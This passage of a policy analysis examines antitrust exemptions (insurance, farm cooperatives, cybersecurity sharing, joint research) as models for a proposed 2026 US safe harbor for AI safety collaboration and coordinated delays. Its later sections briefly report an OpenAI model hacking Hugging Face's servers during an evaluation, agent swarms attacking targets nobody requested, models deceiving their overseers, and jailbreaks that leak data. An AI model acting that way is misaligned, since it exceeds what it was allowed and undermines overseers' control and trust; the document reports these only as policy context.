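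The standard itself was part of the problem, because neither a cooperative's manager nor the official in charge could tell which price would break the law. Frederick (2002), in *Antitrust Status of Farmer Cooperatives*, a history written at the Department of Agriculture, found that no administrative or judicial decision had ever settled when a price is "unduly enhanced". Frederick points out that if the phrase means only "unreasonable", it is like having no standard at all.

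The department also had a conflict of interest, because a 1926 law made it responsible for promoting cooperatives. It gave supervision much less attention. One Secretary created an oversight committee in 1959, and another abolished it in 1972, then revived it in 1975 under pressure from critics. In 1980 a departmental study committee drew up plans for an office to watch selected markets, but the incoming Reagan administration did not pursue them. Also in 1980, Congress barred the FTC, an experienced antitrust enforcer, from examining conduct that Capper-Volstead exempts, even though the department was doing very little to supervise it.

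Supervision may have improved since. GAO later closed its recommendation as implemented, noting that the department was now monitoring cooperatives' prices and had taken administrative action against dairy cooperatives that misused their market power. But according to Frederick, the only change the department had made to its enforcement policy by 2002 was a 1991 notice reminding the public of the complaint procedure. Folsom, in a law review article on the antitrust powers of the Agriculture and Commerce departments, called the arrangement a failure and blamed needless complexity and departmental laxity.

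An exemption can also hinder enforcement against conduct it was never meant to protect. GAO's *Food Assistance* (1992) found that Capper-Volstead made it harder to prosecute dairy cooperatives for rigging bids on milk contracts.

### What economists found about milk prices

Dairy is the only part of this record that economists have studied repeatedly. Federal rules set a minimum price for milk in each regional market, but cooperatives often charged more. In 1989 buyers paid a premium in nearly 98% of these markets, and it came to 5.3% of the minimum price for drinking milk. Part of the premium paid for services such as quality control and evening out the daily supply. To find out whether the rest came from market power, economists tested whether premiums were larger where cooperatives controlled more of the milk.

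The studies described in GAO's 1990 review disagree on whether premiums rose with a cooperative's market share. A Justice Department analysis of 1973–75 found larger premiums where the leading cooperative had a larger share. Babb and Bessler (1983) examined all the federal milk markets from 1966 to 1980, allowed for other influences such as transport costs and the balance of supply and demand, and found no significant relationship in the combined data. Jesse and Johnson (1986) followed individual markets through the 1970s and found a significant link in only 4 of 24. Babb repeated the 1983 study in 1989 with data up to 1987 and a measure of what the cooperatives' services cost, and found a link in the combined data.

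Masson and Eisenstat (1980) instead followed a single market with a dominant cooperative before and after a 1976 court settlement, in which the cooperative agreed with the Justice Department to stop certain exclusionary practices. Premiums fell after the settlement. This is perhaps the most informative result of the group because it shows what happened when the law became stricter, but it comes from one market.

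GAO concluded that the research gave no firm basis for saying whether the Capper-Volstead Act had raised consumer prices. That seems right, and better statistics might not have helped much. Because the exemption applied everywhere, the studies could not compare dairy industries with and without it, and mostly compared strong cooperatives with weaker ones. They also could not establish whether a higher price was an abuse or simply what farmers would have received by bargaining on equal terms.

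The argument that farmers needed an exemption to bargain with buyers on equal terms was still credible in 1990. About 45% of dairy farmers had fewer than 30 cows, while the number of independent plants processing drinking milk had fallen from 3,836 in 1964 to about 600 in 1988. GAO thought many farmers would be in a weak position without cooperatives. The Open Markets Institute opposes the insurers' exemption but wants to keep and strengthen the one for farmers. Large AI developers cannot use this argument because they are not small sellers facing powerful buyers, so they have to base their case for an exemption on danger to the public.

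### Agreements to grow less

The closest parallel to an agreement not to develop a model is an agreement among farmers not to plant. Capper-Volstead allows farmers to jointly set the price of a crop they already have. Congress did not state whether they may also agree to grow less, and Mondaq's *Allegations of Conspiracy to Limit Crop Production Ripe for Analysis Under Capper-Volstead* called it surprising that the question was still open after 90 years.

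In 2004, potato growers formed the United Potato Growers of America, which ran a program to reduce the number of acres planted. According to *The OPEC of Potatoes* (Williams, Zhao and Williams, 2017), within a year the group reportedly controlled more than 60% of the country's fresh potato acreage. It had removed 6.8 million hundredweight of potatoes from the American and Canadian markets, and the open-market price had risen by 48.5%. By 2007 the group had cut acreage by 20%. These figures show that the growers could affect the market price, but not how much of the rise the program caused, because potato prices also change with the weather and demand.

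Potato buyers sued in 2010. In December 2011, Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled that the exemption does not cover "acreage reductions, production restrictions or collusive crop planning", as quoted by the trade news site PotatoPro. The activities that Congress listed in 1922 all come after the harvest. Winmill also thought that a farmer's freedom to grow more when prices are high is an essential protection against abuse of the exemption. If a cooperative sets a high price but cannot control planting, its own members will grow more and bring the price down. GAO had described the same mechanism in milk, where higher prices encourage farmers to produce more and cooperatives can keep the price up only by holding back supply.

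The ruling came on motions to dismiss, before any trial, and other courts do not have to follow it. In *I Can’t Make You Love Me If You Won’t*, Himes treats it as an important limit on the exemption, but Himes's firm represented the buyers. Six years later, Williams and colleagues still answered "maybe" when asking whether farmers may jointly restrict production.

An AI safe harbor's protection could likewise depend on which stages of work the statute names. Suppose Congress protected agreements on "testing, evaluating and releasing" models. A court that followed Winmill could protect two companies that agree to delay releasing a finished model, but not two that agree never to train the model at all. Congress may well want that result, since a company that has trained a model can still release it if the agreement breaks down. But Congress should make that choice in the statute rather than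 leave it to a court.

Egg producers limited supply through rules that look even more like a safety standard. Their trade group, United Egg Producers, adopted animal welfare rules that gave each hen more cage space, so the same building could hold fewer hens. Food companies and grocers argued in several lawsuits that the rules were part of a conspiracy to raise prices. The producers replied that retailers had insisted on the standards. They also argued that the national flock had kept growing and that egg prices had reached historic lows in 2006 and 2007, according to Winston & Strawn's *Conspiracy Claims Against Egg Producers Laid to Rest by Jury*.

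| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct purchasers' class action | Jury found for the producers; appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2020 |
| Grocers' case | Jury found for the producers in December 2019 |
| Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé | Jury found for the food companies in November 2023 |

The producers won the first two trials. In the class action, the appeals court agreed that the rule of reason was the right test, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Defense Verdict in Eggs Class Action*, a notice from EI, a consultancy whose president testified at the trial. MLex (2019) reported the grocers' defeat. The producers lost *Kraft Foods Global, Inc. v. United Egg Producers, Inc* (2023), although the judge also applied the rule of reason to every alleged restraint in that case. Fortune (2023) reported that the jury found they had restricted supply by exporting eggs, slaughtering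 hens early, reducing flocks and setting cage space. Just Food reported that the jury found this had injured the food companies from October 2004 to December 2008, but not from 2009 to 2012. The jury set damages at $17.7 million, which the law triples to more than $53 million, according to Volmert's *Jury orders egg suppliers to pay $17.7 million in damages*. The producers said they would appeal.

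These verdicts concern whether the limits were reasonable, not whether Capper-Volstead covered them. The cases offer some good news for AI developers, because the courts in the class action and the Kraft case both let the egg producers try to justify their output restrictions, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. The producers also had a justification that courts can weigh after *Professional Engineers*, that customers wanted eggs from better-kept hens. AI developers could try a similar justification if business customers were refusing to buy untested models.

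The outcomes were hard to predict. Three juries heard about much the same industry program, with different plaintiffs and evidence, and did not all reach the same verdict. The food companies sued in 2011 and received their verdict twelve years later. Making the program voluntary would not have solved the problem either, because, as the Justice Department pointed out in a brief in the Kraft case, competitors often join anticompetitive agreements willingly to earn more. Robins Kaplan's *Cooperative Production Limits* reports that buyers have also challenged other supply programs, including one in dairy, so the egg and potato cases are not isolated.

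### The tests that Congress's own commission proposed

The Antitrust Modernization Commission held hearings on the exemptions for insurance, ocean shipping and joint exporting, and heard no compelling justification for any of them. In general, it thought Congress should rarely grant exemptions. Four of its twelve members called for repealing the insurance exemption and three others, but the Commission as a body did not call for repeal, so the headline of ThinkAdvisor's *Scrap McCarran, Commission Urges* (2007) goes too far. One commissioner, Jonathan Jacobson, wrote that none of the industries examined had come close to showing that an exemption was truly necessary, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurer Antitrust Exemption Should Be Eliminated, Federal Commission Says* (2007).

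The Antitrust Modernization Commission asked Congress to consider, before granting or renewing an exemption:

- whether the conduct could actually break antitrust law;
- how much the exemption would probably harm consumers;
- whether some goal of society is more important than the benefits of competition.

The Antitrust Modernization Commission recommended that an industry seeking an exemption supply the evidence for it and show that no less restrictive measure would do. It said Congress should hold public hearings and consult the FTC and the Justice Department. If Congress still wants to act, it should exempt as little conduct as possible and consider detrebling, which limits plaintiffs to actual damages instead of triple damages, before granting full immunity. The Commission cited the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) as an example of detrebling. It also wanted every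 exemption to have a sunset clause.

Supporters of an AI safe harbor would find these tests hard to meet. Sharing threat data is probably legal already, so an exemption for it is hard to justify under the first test. Supporters would also have trouble arguing that companies need certainty, because the Commission singled out certainty and stable prices as particularly unpersuasive reasons for an exemption. It argued that hundreds of thousands of businesses manage antitrust risk every day, and that none deserves special relief from an ordinary part of doing business. A coordinated delay easily passes the first test because it is probably illegal, but it also does the most harm to competition, so its defenders must show that the danger is large and that a delay would reduce it.

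The objection to legal certainty is strong when the companies themselves bear the consequences of caution. A shipping line that is too nervous to share port equipment loses some efficiency, and its customers pay a bit more. But when an AI developer is too nervous to warn a rival about a dangerous flaw, most of the people at risk have no connection to either company. Congress therefore has a reason to treat safety warnings differently from ordinary collaboration, provided that fear of antitrust law is suppressing those warnings.

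The commissioners did not all take the strictest view of certainty. Commissioner Burchfield agreed that certainty could not justify immunity but wanted governments to do more advance review of business plans under existing law. Burchfield also valued the certainty that export certificates gave small companies. Commissioner Garza objected that nobody had shown that the export law had harmed competition.

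### Drafting lessons

Vague terms caused trouble in both the McCarran-Ferguson Act and the Capper-Volstead Act. Courts spent decades interpreting "business of insurance" in the first, and "unduly enhanced" in the second gave the Secretary of Agriculture no usable test. An AI statute should list the protected acts and the stage of development at which each is allowed, as the 2021 repeal for health insurers lists what they may still share. It should also let the other participants keep their protection if one does not qualify.

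The choice of supervisor matters more as the protection gets stronger. Agriculture officials told GAO that they did not need to watch prices, because the Justice Department and private plaintiffs could still sue cooperatives that went too far. That was reasonable, but if an AI statute blocks those suits and the supervisor waits for complaints, nobody is left to notice an abuse. Such a statute should require the supervisor to collect information, avoid giving the job to a department that promotes the American AI industry, and leave the FTC free to investigate.

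Congress should expect the companies that benefit from a safe harbor to defend it long after the reasons for it have weakened. The Commission explained that an exemption is worth a lot to a few companies, while each customer loses too little to organize against it. Insurers opposed repeal of their exemption in 2020, and Capper-Volstead has never been amended. AI would follow the same pattern, since a subscriber who waits an extra month for a better model is unlikely to lobby against the law.

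A sunset clause would force Congress to review the safe harbor, but the milk studies show that a review is of little use without data from before the exemption, which economists studying dairy never had. Congress could require companies to report their prices, release dates and safety incidents for a period before the protection begins.

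## Two laws used as templates: cybersecurity sharing and joint research

People who propose AI statutes usually start from two laws that are narrower than the exemptions for insurance and farming. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lets companies warn each other about attacks on their computers and removes liability for a short list of acts. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) covers joint research, joint production and standard setting. It keeps antitrust liability in place but reduces what a company can lose.

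### The 2014 policy statement

In the early 2010s, companies fighting hackers complained about antitrust law much as AI developers do now. They listed it among the risks that arguably discouraged them from talking to each other about cyber threats, according to *FTC and DOJ Release Guidance on Antitrust Implications of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2014). On April 10, 2014, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission responded with a short *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

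The agencies applied the rule of reason. They found that companies almost always share threat data to protect their networks. They also considered the data itself, which is usually very technical. A threat signature, for example, is a string of bits that identifies a piece of malware, and a company that receives one can block the malware. Because a signature reveals nothing about prices, output or business plans, the agencies thought exchanging signatures was unlikely to harm competition.

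One precedent for sharing cybersecurity information dates from 2000, when the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit serving the energy industry, proposed a program in which companies would exchange security practices, known vulnerabilities and eventually live data on attacks. The Justice Department approved of the plan in a business review letter, relying on the institute's promise to ban discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. AI developers could easily accept the bans on discussing prices and purchasing, but the ban on discussing future products would be a problem for companies that test each other's unreleased models.

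In *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*, Baer called properly designed sharing of threat data "an antitrust no-brainer". Congress still passed CISA 2015 20 months later. The FTC and DOJ's policy statement contained no safe harbor or protection from liability, and states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) described the wish for such protection as a main reason that companies had supported legislation.

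Just Security uses this history to argue that guidance will not be enough for AI either, though it accepts that CISA 2015 may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed. It says the law's main benefit was certainty. The history does show that even a very clear statement from both agencies did not end the demand for a statute. But CISA 2015 also authorizes companies to monitor networks for threats and gives them other protection from liability, so its passage doesn't prove that Congress would have acted on the antitrust problem alone.

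### How the cybersecurity exemption works

The antitrust exemption is one subsection of the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* (6 U.S.C. 1503). Any two or more private entities may use it without joining an approved organization, signing a contract, notifying the government or waiting for permission, so an engineer who discovers an attack can call someone at a rival company within minutes.

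The exemption protects three things that one company may give another:

- a cyber threat indicator, which is information about a threat, such as how attackers get around a security control or exploit a vulnerability;
- a defensive measure, which is an action, device, procedure or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to an information system;
- help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat.

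If criminals send infected emails to several banks, the address they send from is an indicator, and a filter that blocks their messages is a defensive measure. A bank that lends engineers to clean up a competitor's network is giving help.

To qualify for the exemption, the companies must also share the information or give the help for the purpose of protecting an information system, or the data stored on it or passing through it. If a bank attached its lending forecast to a malware report, the exemption would cover the report but not the forecast.

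Under a separate provision, 6 U.S.C. 1507(e), the law does not permit companies to fix prices, divide markets, monopolize or organize boycotts. It also does not permit them to exchange price or cost information, customer lists or information about future competitive plans. This list goes further than the power institute's promise, mainly by adding customer lists.

Companies that share information must secure it, remove personal details that they know are unrelated to the threat, and respect any lawful restrictions the sender has placed on its use. A company that receives a warning has no duty to send one back. This keeps sharing voluntary, but it also lets some companies take information without contributing any.

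### How much sharing followed

Official reviews give only indirect evidence about the antitrust exemption, because their counts cover information that passes through a government system called Automated Indicator Sharing. They do not count what companies send each other directly. The figures below come from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). (The "CISA" in that title is the agency that runs the system.)

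| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants outside the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 |

The totals depend heavily on one or two contributors. They collapsed in 2022 because a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million entries stopped taking part. They recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the entries in the collection open to all participants. The fall in participation since 2020 is more worrying because a company can join for free. The private participants who gave feedback found the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the inspector general approached gave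 any.

The quality of the shared indicators has also been a problem. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving the overall quality of the information participants shared. The latest review across several departments, IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 but reported similar complaints. The Commerce Department said that many indicators came with too little context to tell whether they were still relevant. A security center at the Treasury reported receiving information weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Energy Department said companies were tired of the volume of information.

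The same review cites the Justice Department as saying that some companies still believed sharing cyber threat information could raise antitrust issues, although the exemption had been law for about eight years. Their lawyers may not have known about the exemption or trusted it, or the companies may have used antitrust as an excuse not to share. The review does not estimate how many companies held this belief, so it cannot show that the exemption failed. But it suggests that Congress would need to do more than pass an AI exemption to end companies' antitrust fears, for instance by having an agency publish examples of protected conduct.

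### What CISA 2015 reaches in AI

CISA 2015, which Congress extended after its original term ended in September 2025, concerns threats to computers, so it covers some of what AI developers want to discuss. A developer could warn its rivals about hackers trying to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because weights are data stored on an information system. The exemption could also apply when the attacker is an AI model. Just Security mentions an OpenAI model that hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. A description of how the model got in would be an ordinary threat indicator.

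The cybersecurity sharing law doesn't cover most dangers from a model's own abilities. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, and suspects that a rival's model does the same. A warning about this would not serve a cybersecurity purpose, because the advice could kill people but doesn't damage or expose a computer. A warning about a model that deceives the people overseeing it would not qualify either, unless the deception helps the model break into a computer system.

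A warning about a jailbreak prompt probably qualifies under the cybersecurity sharing law if the prompt makes a model reveal another user's private data. It probably does not qualify if the prompt makes the model explain how to produce a poison, even though an engineer would regard the two flaws as closely related.

A cautious lawyer would also have good reason not to rely on the exemption for sharing information about distillation. The companies copying American models use deceptive accounts, which makes their conduct look like an attack, but they receive the same kind of answers as paying customers. The statute's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Developers who exchange lists of suspicious accounts may also be exchanging customer lists, which CISA 2015 does not permit.

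Felstead sees some merit in the argument that CISA 2015 already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but still recommends an express provision for AI. Just Security takes the firmer view that the law does not cover current risks. Just Security is right about biological weapons and loss of control but overstates the gap for stolen weights and models that hack.

The exemption gives little or no protection to coordinated delay. It protects companies that provide something to each other, and a promise not to release a product is hard to describe as "assistance." A lawyer might still argue that developers who hold back models with strong hacking skills are assisting against a cyber threat, since defenders gain time to fix their software.

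Congress could copy the exemption and replace cyber threats with a list of AI dangers. This would keep the exemption's best feature, speed, but the agencies' 2014 reasoning would only partly apply. They had little concern about sharing threat signatures because signatures reveal so little about a business. A report on what an unreleased model can do reveals much more, so an AI version would need tighter limits on who inside the receiving company may see the report and how they may use it.

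### How the joint research law grew

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in October 1984. According to Felstead, its supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits and per se liability was holding back American technology. The *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended the act to companies that make products together and gave it its present name. In 2004 Congress added organizations that develop technical standards.

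The current text, in the U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), defines a joint venture very broadly. Two or more parties can form one without setting up a new company, as long as they carry out a group of activities for a listed purpose. The purposes include experiments, developing or testing basic engineering techniques, building and testing prototypes, joint production, and collecting and exchanging research information. The parties may also run shared facilities and license the results.

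Congress then excluded the activities most likely to hide a cartel. The law does not protect parties who:

- exchange information about costs, sales, prices or marketing, unless the venture reasonably requires it;
- restrict how any party markets, distributes or provides a product, with narrow exceptions for the venture's own products and intellectual property;
- restrict a party's other research, unless this is reasonably required to stop someone misusing proprietary information;
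- restrict production outside the venture;
- divide up a market.

Falling into one of these categories does not make an agreement illegal. The parties simply lose the NCRPA's protection and face ordinary antitrust law.

### What a joint venture gains

The main benefit is that courts must apply the rule of reason, rather than condemn conduct per se, when companies make or perform a contract to carry out a joint venture. Companies get this protection without filing anything, and it covers both federal claims and claims under similar state laws.

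The parties to a joint venture must file to get detrebling. Within 90 days after they sign a written agreement, any party may send the Justice Department and the FTC a notification that names the participants and describes the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a notice in the Federal Register with the participants' names and a general description of the work. Protection begins when the notice appears, or after the 30 days if the agencies miss their deadline. To keep the protection, the venture must report any change in membership within 90 days.

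Filing changes only what a plaintiff can recover. The government does not approve the venture or judge whether it is useful. If customers prove that a notified venture illegally cost them $200 million, they would receive that amount, normally with interest, plus their legal costs, instead of treble damages of $600 million. The limit applies only if the notification describes the conduct and the lawsuit is filed after the notification takes effect. A company that files a vague or incomplete description therefore risks paying treble damages.

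The NCRPA also changes the rule on attorney's fees. Normally, only plaintiffs can recover their fees when they win an antitrust case. Under the NCRPA, a joint venture that wins can also recover its fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. This should discourage the weakest lawsuits but have little effect on plaintiffs with plausible cases.

Counting notifications would not show how many ventures exist because of the law. Some companies that file would have worked together anyway, and some that do not file may still rely on the rule of reason, which applies automatically. To measure the law's effect, an economist would need to know which projects companies would have abandoned without it.

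Under the 2004 amendment, an organization that develops voluntary standards is judged under the rule of reason and can file to limit its liability to actual rather than treble damages, provided its procedures are open and balanced and include due process, consensus and a right of appeal. But Congress excluded participating companies from the definition of such an organization. If a standards body broke antitrust law while writing a test for AI models, a developer whose employees had helped write the test could still owe treble damages, even if the body had limited its own liability. A small group of leading developers might also struggle to meet the requirements of openness and balance.

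### What each law would cover if applied to AI

The two laws overlap less than their common use as templates suggests.

| Agreement | CISA 2015 | NCRPA, if the parties have a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about attacks on a developer's network | Yes | Yes, as part of joint research |
| Lists of accounts suspected of distillation | Doubtful | Perhaps, if a research project on detection needs them |
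| Warnings that a model can help build a biological weapon | No | Yes, as part of joint research |
| Testing each other's models | Only for threats to computers | Yes |
| Pooled computing for safety research | Only for threats to computers | Yes |
| Common evaluation standards | Only for threats to computers | Yes for a qualifying standards body; no for its members |
| Coordinated delay | Almost certainly not | No |

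Joint testing fits the NCRPA best. Felstead thinks the law would likely cover developers who jointly design red-teaming protocols (methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or exchange benchmarks of model robustness. The exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models looks like the kind of systematic study Congress had in mind, if a contract governed it. Testing unreleased models could qualify too, but the companies would have to limit what they exchange. The testers need access to the model and may need to know when their results are due, but they do not need to know the model's planned price.

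The NCRPA does not cover coordinated delay at any stage of development, because a different exclusion applies at each one. An agreement not to train a model restricts the parties' other research, an agreement not to finish one restricts production, and an agreement not to release one restricts how the parties provide a product.

### Felstead's proposal to amend the NCRPA

Felstead (2025) proposes an exception for pauses in development that respond to a safety problem. Developers would have to show that the pause is linked to reducing a risk, and to agree on it through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Felstead would limit the exception to narrowly defined triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or a dangerous ability that emerges in a model.

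One advantage of the proposal is that companies and agencies already know how to use the NCRPA. It would also leave enforcers free to challenge a pause that was really a cartel, and because the law never gives full immunity, customers could still recover their actual losses. Felstead offers the idea as a starting point and leaves open who would review a pause, how long it could last and how strong the evidence of danger must be.

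Felstead calls the necessary amendments modest, but a single exception for limits on output would not be enough. Congress would need to change the exclusions for research, production and marketing. Otherwise, a court might protect an agreement to delay a release but condemn an agreement to stop training.

A more serious problem is that courts applying the NCRPA would still judge a pause under the rule of reason. The law has courts consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and the engineers in *Professional Engineers* lost because courts could consider only effects on competition. Developers could therefore avoid per se condemnation but still lose. To protect a pause reliably, Congress would also have to tell courts to count safety as a benefit, and perhaps how to weigh it against higher prices or slower progress. Without that instruction, the main benefit to developers would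 be lower damages.

Felstead also raises the possibility of treating a shared auditor as a standards body, so that the rule of reason would apply when the auditor's tests trigger pauses at several companies. This route looks weak because, even if the auditor met the procedural requirements, the protection would cover the auditor and not the developers who stopped work.

### Urgent exchanges without a contract

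The NCRPA's reliance on contracts is an obstacle even for agreements it clearly covers. Felstead notes that the definition of a joint venture seems broad enough to include informal cooperation, but the guarantee of the rule of reason applies only to a party making or performing a contract. Notification requires a written agreement. Just Security argues that formal contracts will often be unsuitable for fast-moving AI research, so notification will generally be unavailable.

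This objection is strongest when the companies have no existing relationship. Developers who work together regularly, like the Frontier Model Forum's members, could sign one agreement in advance to cover later emergencies. They could start sharing without waiting for the government, because they have 90 days after signing to file.

The effect of lacking a contract also depends on what the companies exchange. In 2014 the agencies said that they typically judge information sharing under the rule of reason, with or without the NCRPA. Two engineers who discuss a dangerous flaw by phone would therefore probably get that test anyway, and would mainly lose the chance of detrebling. That loss may still worry a startup's lawyer. A startup that finds a flaw in OpenAI's model but has no agreement with OpenAI could not use the NCRPA's notification procedure until the two companies had signed one. CISA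 2015 would let the startup call at once if the flaw exposed a computer system, but neither law would protect the call if the flaw instead helped people make a biological weapon.

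## The proposals for AI and where they stand

Congress has had a specific text to consider since June 2026, but the idea is older. In April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published twelve tentative ideas for US policy, including a narrow antitrust safe harbor for collaboration on AI safety and security. Muehlhauser expected developers to collaborate more usefully if antitrust rules clearly allowed it, but warned that lawmakers would have to define the protection carefully to preserve the aims of antitrust policy. The suggestion was a few lines long and included no draft statutory language.

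### From a suggestion to a draft

In a 2024 passage that Just Security quotes, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without a statutory safe harbor, cautious lawyers at the leading AI companies would probably not let ordinary employees cooperate, or even communicate, to any significant extent with their counterparts at other companies. It thought either guidance or a safe harbor might change that.

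The Law Reform Institute developed a legislative proposal in May 2025 and later urged the Justice Department and the FTC to address AI security in their new collaboration guidelines. It advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill and has expressed support for it. The people who developed the 2025 proposal also wrote the Just Security article, which is therefore the work of advocates.

Concern about China gave the idea more political appeal in 2026. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Just Security also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared the hacking abilities of closed models and open-weight models (those anyone can download). The open models were 6 to 10 months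 behind in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026. Distillation is only one possible reason the gap narrowed. Still, supporters could now present an antitrust exemption as a way to protect an American lead, which is easier to defend in Congress than a favor to some of the country's largest companies.

### Two amendments to the defense bill

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the first of the 2026 texts on June 18, two weeks after Meserole told a House subcommittee that antitrust law was holding back talks on distillation. Latta proposed adding it to the annual defense policy bill. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so members often try to attach measures that might never get a vote on their own.

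The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains two exemptions. One protects companies that share information or assistance about listed AI security risks. The other protects exchanges meant to coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting AI, if the companies first notify the government.

On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a very similar amendment to the Senate's defense bill, S. 4784. Its text is in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), with that day's other amendments. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which is the usual way of holding an amendment for possible later action, not a rejection. Senators submitted 108 amendments to the defense bill that day, so submission alone was little indication of an amendment's chances.

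The senators kept most of Latta's language but removed the FTC from the notice requirement, so companies planning a delay would notify only the Attorney General. Ten days later, on July 23, Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill in the Senate, and Latta and Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House. The bill had one sponsor from each party in each chamber.

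### What the 2026 bill contains

The bill is short. The text in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* takes several definitions from CISA 2015 and follows that law's basic approach of declaring that certain conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. Its main parts are:

- **Risks.** A list of six kinds of AI security risk determines which agreements can qualify.
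- **Sharing.** Two or more organizations outside the federal government may exchange information or assistance about those risks.
- **Delay.** They may also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, use or release of AI, after written notice to the Justice Department.
- **Use of shared material.** Anyone who receives information or assistance must use it for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.
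- **Proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defense, so companies must prove that they qualify.
- **Limits and private suits.** The sharing exemption does not permit price fixing and certain other familiar antitrust violations, and private plaintiffs can still sue over conduct that the bill does not exempt.
- **Secrecy.** The Justice Department must keep notices of a delay from the public.
- **Injunctions.** The Attorney General may ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law.

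The bill does not require the government to approve an agreement, and it has no sunset clause. It also does not regulate AI developers, so a company that never joins a safety agreement would have no new duties.

The official long title describes a bill about "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks", but the bill also covers agreements to delay models. The delay provision goes much further, because sharing information about risks is probably already lawful and a binding agreement to delay a model probably is not. A member of Congress could reasonably support the information-sharing provision and oppose the delay provision, but the bill combines them.

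### How the bill differs from the Latta amendment

In the five weeks between the Latta amendment and the bill, the sponsors made several changes, most of which favor companies that want to coordinate a delay.

| Question | Latta amendment, June 18 | The 2026 bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the delay provision protect? | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinating a delay or entering into an agreement to delay |
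| Who receives notice? | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| Who may seek an injunction under the text? | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
| When may they seek one against conduct that violates antitrust law? | When either agency determines that the companies are not acting in good faith or are "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | When the companies cannot prove good faith and an exclusive security purpose, or when the Attorney General shows that their actions are reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall |
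| Which risks count? | Weapons; critical infrastructure; loss of oversight; dangerous self-improvement; theft or use by a hostile nation; unauthorized access | The same six categories, with distillation added to theft by a hostile nation and "national economic security" removed from the infrastructure category |

The first row matters most to a company that wants to delay a model. Under both Latta's wording and the Senate amendment, a plaintiff could argue that the exemption covered the companies' conversations about a delay but not the delay itself. The bill removes this weakness by expressly protecting agreements.

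The grounds for an injunction also changed. Suppose two developers agree in good faith to hold back models that are very good at hacking for six months, and customers pay more for the older models in the meantime. Under the Latta amendment, the FTC could decide that the agreement was unreasonably anticompetitive and ask a court to stop it, even if it made the public safer. Under the bill, if the companies had proved their good faith and purpose, higher prices would not be enough to justify an injunction. The Attorney General would have to show that the delay was likely to make AI more dangerous overall, perhaps because it kept a useful tool from people who defend computer networks.

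Latta's version also left companies less certain of their protection, because they would have had no exemption at all if either agency made such a finding. Companies could sign an agreement under a sympathetic administration and lose their protection under the next one, possibly in private suits as well. The bill reduces that uncertainty, but does so by taking away much of the government's power to object on competition grounds. Just Security considers abuse of the bill's protections highly unlikely because of its other safeguards. That judgment is more plausible for dishonest agreements than for sincere ones that turn out to be expensive for customers.

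The two lists of risks are much more alike. Latta's amendment already covered distillation under unauthorized access, which included automated querying designed to copy a model's abilities. The bill mentions distillation again in its first category, alongside theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* about seven weeks after the bill was introduced. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that, in the incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. Amodei thought that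 spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

The essay proposes three steps. In the first, each leading company gives outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Antitrust law is not a major obstacle to this step, because each company can let evaluators in without an agreement with its rivals.

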